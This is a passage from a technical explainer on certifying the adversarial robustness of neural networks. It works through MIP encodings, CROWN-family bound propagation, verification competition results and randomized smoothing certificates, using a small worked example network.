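| MNIST, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 |
| MNIST, certified training by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 |

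The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but the one trained on PGD examples had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs as the one given certified training, and it took 39 times as long to verify. The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain verification time, since the CIFAR-10 network has the most and is still among the quicker networks to verify. The network with only 500 ReLUs was the slowest. Its adversarial error is known only to lie between 14.36% and 30.81%, and the MIP search ran out of time on 372 images that the certificate designed for its training method proved robust.

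Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of this network's weights were close to zero. When they set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero, the network's ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the upper bound on adversarial error fell to 18.26%.

Networks trained without regard to verification can be much harder to verify. Liao and colleagues ran a full MIP encoding for up to 10,000 seconds per image on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, at ε = 0.026. It certified 40% of the images and took 6,100 seconds per image on average. Attacks showed that only another 10% were not robust, so half of the images remained undecided. A newer branch-and-bound verifier decided every image they tried on a 107,496-ReLU CIFAR-10 network in about two seconds each, because certified training had made that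 network easy to verify.

The choice of solver also affects the result. Tjeng and colleagues obtained the exact error of 4.38% with the commercial solver Gurobi. With the same encoding, two free solvers gave only ranges: 4.30% to 4.82% for Cbc and 3.50% to 7.30% for GLPK. Verification by MIP therefore benefits from general progress in solvers, although the worst case remains exponential. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite speed-ups of a thousand to a million times since the early 2000s from better algorithms and hardware combined.

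### Tighter constraints and their cost

Tightening the relaxation can also reduce branching. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the big-M encoding is loose because it uses only the ReLU's total input b, not the separate values that add up to it.

In the example network at ε = 1, the first ReLU has the input b1 = x1 + x2. At the point (1, −1) this input is zero, and the triangle allows f1 to be as large as 1. But f1 must also satisfy f1 ≤ 1 + x2, whether the ReLU is active or inactive. If it is active, f1 equals x1 + x2, and x1 is at most 1. If it is inactive, f1 is zero, and 1 + x2 is never negative. At (1, −1) this constraint forces f1 to be zero, which is its true value. Similarly, f2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two constraints gives f1 + f2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the solver finds the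 exact answer without branching.

Anderson and colleagues derive all the constraints of this type and prove that they give the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU whose inputs vary independently between fixed limits. The combined relaxation of a whole network can still be loose. Without these constraints, the big-M relaxation of a ReLU that adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ, can overstate the output by nγ/2 at some corners of the input range.

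A ReLU with n inputs has 2^n of these constraints, one for each subset of its inputs, which is too many to list. But the solver can find the most violated one in time proportional to n, so it can start from the big-M encoding, solve the relaxation, add a constraint that the solution violates, and repeat. Each added constraint makes the later linear programs larger. An older "extended" encoding is equally tight for a single ReLU and avoids the 2^n constraints, but it gives every neuron its own copy of all its inputs, so the number of variables grows with the product of neighbouring layers' widths.

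Anderson and colleagues compared the encodings on two MNIST networks with 692 ReLUs each. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights that also left more ReLUs stable. For each network they ran 100 queries at ε = 0.1, each covering one image and one wrong label, with a 30-minute limit. The times are geometric means, adjusted to reduce the influence of very short runs.

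| Encoding | Ordinary training (s) | L1 regularisation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M plus the new constraints | 174 | 9 |
| Extended | 890 | 1,120 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's standard cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Big-M with no added constraints | 1,800 | 1,646 |

Cuts are extra constraints that a solver adds to tighten its relaxation, and Gurobi generates general-purpose ones by default. Even with these cuts and the big-M encoding, Gurobi did not finish 79 of the 100 queries on the ordinary network. The new constraints made solving about seven times faster on that network and 47 times faster on the regularised network, where every query finished within two minutes.

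## How do current verifiers search faster than a general solver?

The SMT and MIP verifiers described so far are both forms of branch and bound, as Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues pointed out in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018). They differ in how they split the problem, which branch they examine next and how they compute bounds.

A verifier's speed depends heavily on its bounds. A loose bound leaves a branch open, and every further split adds two more branches. But a tight bound can take so long to compute that the verifier would have finished sooner with a looser bound and more branches. A MIP solver typically solves a linear program in each branch. The leading verifiers mostly use linear bound propagation instead, which consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many branches at once.

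### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

The best-known version of linear bound propagation is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input b lies between l and u, then

αb ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

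The upper line is the top edge of the triangle in the MIP relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU output that lowers the margin with its upper line and each one that raises the margin with its lower line, so the result never exceeds the true margin. Next, it writes each b in terms of the previous layer's outputs and repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain.

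In the example network, both ReLU inputs lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each upper line is b/2 + ε. Both outputs lower the margin, which gives

m ≥ 2.5 − (b1/2 + ε) − (b2/2 + ε) = 2.5 − 2ε − x1.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = ε, where it equals 2.5 − 3ε. CROWN therefore certifies the origin for ε below 0.833, the same as the triangle relaxation, without solving a linear program. Interval arithmetic certifies it only up to 0.625 because it keeps only a range for each neuron. CROWN keeps a formula, so it can use the fact that x2 raises one ReLU's input and lowers the other's by the same amount.

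The last step is just as simple for a network with many inputs. If the final formula is c·x + d and the original input is x0, the formula's smallest value in the l-infinity set is c·x0 + d minus ε times the sum of the absolute values in c. For an l2 set, the Euclidean length of c replaces that sum.

### Choosing better slopes

CROWN fixes each slope α in advance by a simple rule. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, in small steps that tighten the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early leaves the bound looser but still sound. According to the developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues' competition report, the method also optimises the bounds on hidden neurons and on the final output together.

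The slopes don't affect the example's certificate, because both ReLUs lower the margin and only their upper lines matter. They would matter if the margin fed into another ReLU, since the verifier would then need an upper limit on the margin too. At ε = 1, the margin's true maximum is 2.5. Slopes of 1 give an upper limit of 4.5, slopes of 0.5 give 3.5, and slopes of 0 give exactly 2.5.

### The convex relaxation barrier

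Better slopes can tighten the bound only up to a limit. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph between l and u, so a method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its total input b, cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle does for the same l and u. In the example, l and u are already exact, so no such method can certify more than 0.833 without splitting.

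In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that methods relaxing each ReLU separately could give for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Even these bounds did little to close the gap between existing certificates and the results of PGD attacks. Much of the looseness therefore came from the relaxation itself, and faster or better-tuned versions of it could not remove that looseness.

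A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing several ReLUs together. In the example, the triangles allow f1 + f2 to reach 3ε, although the four-case table shows that it never exceeds 2ε. A joint relaxation of both ReLUs can include f1 + f2 ≤ 2ε as a constraint, which certifies the full radius of 1.25. But a layer with 500 unstable ReLUs has 124,750 pairs, and far more groups of three, so a verifier must choose which groups to relax jointly.

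Splitting is another way past, because a ReLU in a known state needs no relaxation and the bounds tighten as the search goes deeper.

### Using the splits

A split also restricts the inputs. The branch where the first ReLU is active covers only inputs for which b1 is not negative. A linear program can include this condition directly, but CROWN minimises its final formula over the whole perturbation set, including any inputs where b1 is negative.

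β-CROWN brings the condition into bound propagation. Consider the branch of the example where both ReLUs are active, at ε = 1, and suppose again that the verifier needs an upper limit on the margin. The margin in this branch is 2.5 − 2·x1. Over the whole square its maximum is 4.5, at x1 = −1, but there b1 and b2 cannot both be positive or zero, so the point lies outside the branch. β-CROWN adds β1·b1 + β2·b2 to the formula, with neither β below zero. Both terms are at least zero everywhere in the branch, so the new formula is still a valid upper limit. With both β's at 1, the added terms equal 2·x1 and cancel the −2·x1, and the upper limit falls to 2.5.

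The method needs only one extra number, β, for each split ReLU in a bound. It can optimise the β's by gradient steps along with the α's, so it accounts for splits without calling a linear programming solver in each branch.

### Adding cuts and removing inputs

GCP-CROWN adds the cutting planes, or cuts, of MIP solvers to bound propagation. Each cut gets its own adjustable weight, as each split does in β-CROWN. The example has two useful cuts, f1 ≤ ε + x2 and f2 ≤ ε − x2, which are the constraints of Anderson and colleagues written for any ε. Adding them gives f1 + f2 ≤ 2ε, so a verifier with both cuts certifies the full radius without branching.

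BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024), derives cuts from branches the search has already closed. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample has the third ReLU active and the seventh inactive. If a3 and a7 are their 0-or-1 variables, the inequality a3 − a7 ≤ 0 excludes that combination in the rest of the search. NeuralSAT's conflict clauses record the same kind of fact, but an inequality can also tighten the relaxation while both variables still have fractional values.

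Clip-and-Verify, which the same development team added for the 2025 competition, removes parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample. The example shows why this helps. At ε = 1, CROWN's formula is m ≥ 0.5 − x1. A counterexample needs a margin of zero or less, so its x1 must be at least 0.5, and the verifier can discard three quarters of the square. In the remaining quarter, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The upper lines become 0.8b + 0.4, and CROWN's formula becomes

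m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(b1 + b2) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6·x1.

This is at least 0.1 because x1 is at most 1. The verifier has therefore proved that the origin is robust at ε = 1 without splitting on any ReLU.

| Method on the example network, without splitting | Certifies the origin for ε below |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.625 |
| Triangle relaxation or CROWN | 0.833 |
| CROWN with one round of clipping | 1.025 |
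| CROWN with repeated clipping | 1.25 |
| Bound propagation with the two cuts | 1.25 |
| Exact robust radius | 1.25 |

Larger networks rarely give such clean results. The developers report that clipping reduced problem size and total running time by more than 50% each when they verified neural networks used to prove that a control system is stable. Those networks have only a few inputs, so the reductions may not carry over to image classifiers.

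Whether a verifier should split inputs or ReLUs also depends on the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has only five, so halving the range of one can tighten every bound considerably. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving one pixel's range has almost no effect on the bounds, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

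α,β-CROWN is the verifier that combines all these methods. It also includes GenBaB, which extends branching to activation functions other than the ReLU, and for smaller networks it can pass the tight bounds from α-CROWN to a MIP solver.

### The 2025 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In many queries, the property is an image classifier's robustness around one test image. Queries are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits in each benchmark can total at most six hours.

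As Kaulen and colleagues describe, a tool in 2025 earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, got nothing for an undecided query and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Finishing sooner within the time limit earned no bonus. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, so a benchmark of 20 queries counted as much as one of 1,000.

The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams could choose a machine with many processors, such as one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU. They chose their tools' settings before the organisers released the final queries. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. These are the results on the 16 main benchmarks.

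| Place | Tool | Score | Queries settled | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | Linear bound propagation |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | Clause learning with approximate bounds |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | Zonotopes |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | Zonotopes |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | Star sets |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | Star sets |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | Sampling |

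Zonotopes and star sets are shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. A verifier computes them layer by layer, from the input to the output. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Because different neurons can share these numbers, a zonotope keeps some of the dependencies between neurons that interval arithmetic loses. On the example network, it certifies the same 0.833 as CROWN. A star set adds linear constraints on the shared numbers, which makes it more precise but requires linear programming.

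nnenum settled more queries than NNV but finished behind it, because it entered only 11 benchmarks against NNV's 15. SobolBox's count is not comparable with the others. It searches for violations by sampling, and its developers describe its "unsatisfiable" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the organisers presented the results in July. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that its 2024 win was its fourth in a row, so it has now won six consecutive competitions. It settled 3,164 of the main queries (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

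Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108 queries settled. A team at Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines most of the methods above, including zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes, MIP and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. On one text-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT settled 963 of 1,080 queries but scored zero under the penalty for wrong answers, because the organisers rejected 86 of its answers.

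α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 of the benchmark's current queries about the older ACAS Xu aircraft networks, each within the 116-second limit. Reluplex sometimes needed days for a single network, while PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries in the published results. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

Image classifiers are harder to verify, and the table shows how many queries about the larger ones the four leading tools settled. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. VGG-16 is a large classifier for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch's features depend on the other patches.

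| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 19 to 21 layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet, 19 layers | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

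These counts are not certified accuracies, because the benchmark proposers selected the queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could already certify and kept a small share with known adversarial examples. They also trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN, which tends to make a network easier to verify.

The most impressive-looking result, on VGG-16, doesn't show that verifiers can handle ordinary ImageNet classifiers in general. It covers only 18 queries, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel changes, most of the network's ReLUs are likely to stay stable, whatever its size.

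The vision transformers are much smaller but still harder to verify. They have two or three layers, classify about 60% of the test images correctly, and are tested at an l-infinity radius of only 1/255. Their proposers made them unusually shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, because full-sized transformers are so hard to verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The proposers had already removed most images with adversarial examples, so a false proof might go undetected on this benchmark. The organisers also rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

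The verifier α,β-CROWN still runs out of time on some images, even with networks designed for verification. For a new benchmark, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with a certified training method. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37%. But the share of timeouts rose from 6.58% to 14.33%, and certified accuracy fell from 66.04% to 60.28%.

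The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include easy, hard and previously unsolved ones, with an average time limit of six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

### How much the search contributes

Kaulen also entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the query. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN roughly measures how much branching, cuts and the other refinements add.

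| 2026 queries settled | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, all main benchmarks | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs, all main benchmarks | 544 | 1,982 |
| Proofs, malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Proofs, ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Proofs, CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| Proofs, new certified-training benchmark | 0 | 27 |

A simple attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winning tool, while bounds without branching produced only 27% as many proofs. The winning tool's additional methods therefore help mostly with proving robustness. The comparison somewhat exaggerates their value, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that CROWN can certify alone. On the malware classifiers, which take programs as images, the branching search added only one proof.

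Another benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs. It rewrites a network so that some stable ReLUs become unstable while the network still computes the same function. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but makes it harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, which included both original and rewritten networks, while NeuralSAT settled 108 and PyRAT 94.

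### Different tools solve different queries

Two tools with similar total scores may settle different queries, which a ranking by total score does not show. In the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other could not.

The 2026 results contain a similar case. On the new certified-training benchmark of 60 queries, NeuralSAT produced 16 proofs and 4 counterexamples, while PyRAT produced 6 proofs and 10 counterexamples. Neither tool settled more than 20 queries, but running both would have settled at least 26, since NeuralSAT's 16 proofs and PyRAT's 10 counterexamples must concern different queries. Combining tools helps less at the top of the ranking. α,β-CROWN alone settled 38 of the same queries, and on most benchmarks in 2026 no other tool settled more.

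## How does randomized smoothing turn noise into a guarantee?

The SMT, MIP and branch-and-bound verifiers analyze a network's weights, and they slow down as more ReLUs become unstable. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and counts how often it predicts each class. It doesn't analyze the weights, so it works with a classifier of any size or design. However, it certifies a new classifier instead of the original one, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

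### A vote among noisy copies

The original network is called the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give to x plus random noise. The noise is usually Gaussian, with an independent random number of mean zero and standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. The user chooses one σ for all inputs.

At the origin with σ = 1, the example network's two ReLU inputs, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, are independent, and each is positive half the time. So each of the four cases from the first section occurs for a quarter of the noisy copies.

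| Active ReLUs | Label B requires | Share of all noisy copies labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x1 ≥ 1.25 | 9.45% |
| Only the first | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | 1.93% |
| Only the second | x1 − x2 ≥ 2.5 | 1.93% |
| Neither | Impossible | 0 |

In the first row, the points with label A fill a quarter of the square where |x1| and |x2| are below 1.25. The noise lands in that square with probability 0.789² = 0.622, so 15.55% of the copies have both ReLUs active and label A. This leaves 9.45% for label B. In the second row, x1 + x2 has standard deviation √2 and reaches 2.5 in 3.86% of the copies, and the second ReLU is inactive in half of those. The total probability of label A is about 0.867.

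### The theorem and its proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input to change the outcome of this vote. Suppose that under the noise the base classifier returns label A with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB. The smoothed classifier then returns A at every point whose l2 distance from the input is less than

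R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With only two labels, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.867) is 1.11, so the smoothed classifier is certifiably robust at the origin up to an l2 radius of 1.11.

The proof for two labels assumes only that the base classifier assigns label A to a fraction pA of the noisy copies of the input. When an attacker moves the input by δ, all the noisy copies move by δ too. The worst case is the classifier that fits this assumption and assigns label A to the smallest fraction of the shifted copies, and the proof calculates that fraction.

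The worst-case base classifier is the one that most helps the attacker. It can give label B to any set of points with a total probability of 1 − pA in the original cloud, and it does the most damage when that set has as much probability as possible in the shifted cloud. The set should therefore consist of the points where the shifted density is largest relative to the original density. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the shifted density to the original increases steadily in the direction of δ and is constant in perpendicular directions. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, and returns B for everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

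Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. To leave a share pA on the near side, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original input. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the l2 length of δ, so A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which proves the theorem for two labels.

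With more labels, the worst case has two flat boundaries, one for A's share and one for the runner-up's. The runner-up's share can grow to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the two shares become equal at the radius R. Knowing pB can increase the certified radius considerably. If A has probability 0.7 and no other label has more than 0.2, the full formula gives 0.68σ, while the two-label form, which assigns the remaining 0.3 to a single rival, gives 0.52σ.

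The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself. The example network's own l2 radius at the origin is 1.25, so the certified radius of 1.11 also holds for the network, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If a network is robust to random noise around an input but has an adversarial example very close to it, the smoothed classifier can still receive a large certificate at that input, even though a single run of the network on the adversarial example returns the wrong label.

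### How tight is the bound?

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from pA, pB and σ alone. For any change to the input longer than R, some base classifier has these same probabilities, but its smoothed version changes its label. For a linear base classifier with two labels, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and the formula returns the exact distance to the decision boundary.

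For any other base classifier, the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate indicates. In the example, label A's probability falls to one half at a distance of 1.16, slightly beyond the certified 1.11. The gap can be much larger, as with a base classifier that takes a single number as input and returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, it labels 46% of the noisy copies B at zero and fewer at every other point, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its robust radius is infinite. The theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 at zero, because the only fact it uses about the base classifier is that A's probability there is 0.54.

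The 1.16 is also smaller than the network's own radius of 1.25, because smoothing has moved the decision boundary closer to the origin. The region with label A is convex, so noise centred on a point on its edge falls mostly outside it.

### From differential privacy to the exact radius

Voting over noisy copies predates the theorem. Cohen and colleagues mention two earlier groups that used similar techniques as defences without proving any guarantee. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues then proved the first guarantee and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. They called their method PixelDP, after differential privacy, a framework for releasing statistics about a dataset without revealing much about any one person in it.

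Differential privacy adds enough noise that a small change to the input changes the probability of any output only slightly. For Gaussian noise, a standard result limits the change to a factor e^β plus a small constant γ, and a larger σ allows smaller values of both. Lecuyer and colleagues applied this limit to labels. The label A is safe if it is still more probable than the runner-up after A's probability falls and the runner-up's rises by as much as the limit allows. The resulting radius is valid but small, because the limit has to hold for every possible output and is not exact for any of them.

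Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy inequality with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Applying the same function to samples from two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The label distributions for the original and shifted clouds therefore diverge no more than the clouds do, and the divergence between a Gaussian and its shifted copy has a simple formula. Cohen and colleagues made the bound tight by finding the worst base classifier directly.

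All three radii depend only on σ and the label probabilities, so they can be compared directly. In the example, where σ = 1 and label A has probability 0.867, the privacy bound certifies a radius of 0.33, the Rényi bound 0.89 and the exact bound 1.11.

### Certifying from samples

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure first runs the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the input, 100 in most of their experiments, and takes the most common label as its guess. It then draws a fresh sample, usually of 100,000 copies, counts how often the guessed label appears, and uses the count to compute a lower bound on pA. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound); otherwise it abstains.

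The second sample has to be fresh because the guessed label is the one that happened to appear most often in the first, so reusing that sample would overstate the label's probability. A wrong guess does little harm, since a label that is not the most probable one will rarely get a bound above one half. The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson limit, the value of pA at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier is not robust.

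In the example with σ = 1, a typical sample of 1,000 copies contains about 867 with label A. The lower bound on pA is then 0.831, which certifies a radius of 0.96. A typical sample of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.10, close to the 1.11 that the exact probability would give.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so no input can get a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), including when the base classifier returns the same label for every possible input. At α = 0.001, this limit is about 2.46σ for 1,000 samples and 3.81σ for 100,000. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

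A larger σ raises the ceiling, but the base classifier then has to label noisier copies of the input. The example network at the origin shows both effects.

| σ | pA | Radius from the exact pA | Typical radius from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999997 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.498 | None for label A | Abstains |

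At σ = 0.25 the sampling ceiling limits the certificate. At σ = 3 the noise is so strong that label B narrowly wins, so the smoothed classifier disagrees with the network at the origin. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies this effect for a class whose region is a ball. For a ball of radius 1 in 30 dimensions, the certified radius at the centre falls to zero once σ reaches 0.184, because about half of the noisy copies land outside the ball.

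Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains if the difference could easily be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of the images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the robust radius. Such a change can leave A's probability barely above one half, and the procedure will then usually abstain even though the smoothed classifier's true answer is still A. The certificate guarantees that the true answer stays the same within the radius, but not that a small sample will be enough to identify it.

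### The first ImageNet results

When Cohen and colleagues published their results in 2019, smoothing was the only method that had certified classifiers on full-sized ImageNet photographs. They used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and trained one copy on noisy images for each σ, because a network trained only on clean photographs may not recognise noisy ones. They certified 500 images with 100,000 samples per image and α = 0.001. The column for radius 0 gives clean accuracy, the share of unchanged images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, and the other columns give certified accuracy.

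| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The best certified accuracies at radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 are 49%, 37%, 19% and 12%. The paper's summary lists the corresponding clean accuracies as 67%, 57%, 57% and 44%, but the 57% for radius 2 seems to be a mistake. It is the clean accuracy at σ = 0.5, where the number of samples limits the certified radius to 1.91, so no image can be certified at radius 2. The 19% comes from σ = 1, where the clean accuracy is 44%.

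The same ceiling explains why certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 falls from 29% to zero between radii 1.5 and 2. With 100,000 samples, the procedure cannot certify a radius above 1.91, even for images that remain robust beyond it.

An l2 change of length 1 can alter a single pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8 each. Certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3 is far above the 0.1% clean accuracy of random guessing on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But a user who wants any certificates at that radius has to accept a classifier that misclassifies more than half of unchanged photographs.

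Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the certified accuracies are estimates. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that gives a lower bound on the true figure. For 500 images and 99.9% confidence, the correction lowers each figure by about one percentage point, so the 49% becomes 48%.

### Noise for other norms

Gaussian noise gives l2 certificates because its density is the same in every direction. Other perturbation sets require other noise distributions. For the l1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all coordinates, uniform noise gives a certificate with a particularly simple proof.

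Suppose the noise added to each coordinate is uniform between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube. If the attacker moves one coordinate by r, the cube shifts and a fraction r/(2λ) of its volume no longer overlaps the original. Spreading the same total change over several coordinates never reduces the overlap. Label A's probability can therefore fall by at most r/(2λ), and A keeps its majority as long as r is less than 2λ(pA − 1/2).

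*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this result. Suppose every coordinate receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution with a log-concave density, such as a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distribution. The l1 radius is then the value below which a share pA of the noise in one coordinate falls. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise. These are the l1 radii when the standard deviation is 1 in each coordinate.

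| pA | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise gives the largest when it is nearly unanimous. The radius certified with uniform noise can never exceed λ, which is 1.73 here. In practice, pA also depends on the type of noise, because a network may recognise an image better under one type than another, so only an experiment can show which works best.

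On standard datasets, uniform noise did better than Laplace noise at every l1 radius that Yang and colleagues reported. The Laplace results come from earlier work by Teng and colleagues.

| l1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
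| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Yang and colleagues also show that the best noise has surfaces of equal density shaped like the norm's Wulff crystal, a term from physics for the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy. This shape is a cube for l1 and a sphere for l2. The noise is optimal for inputs where label A barely has a majority, but it may not be the best choice for inputs that the base classifier labels with confidence. For l-infinity, the certified radius shrinks as the input dimension grows, whatever noise is used.

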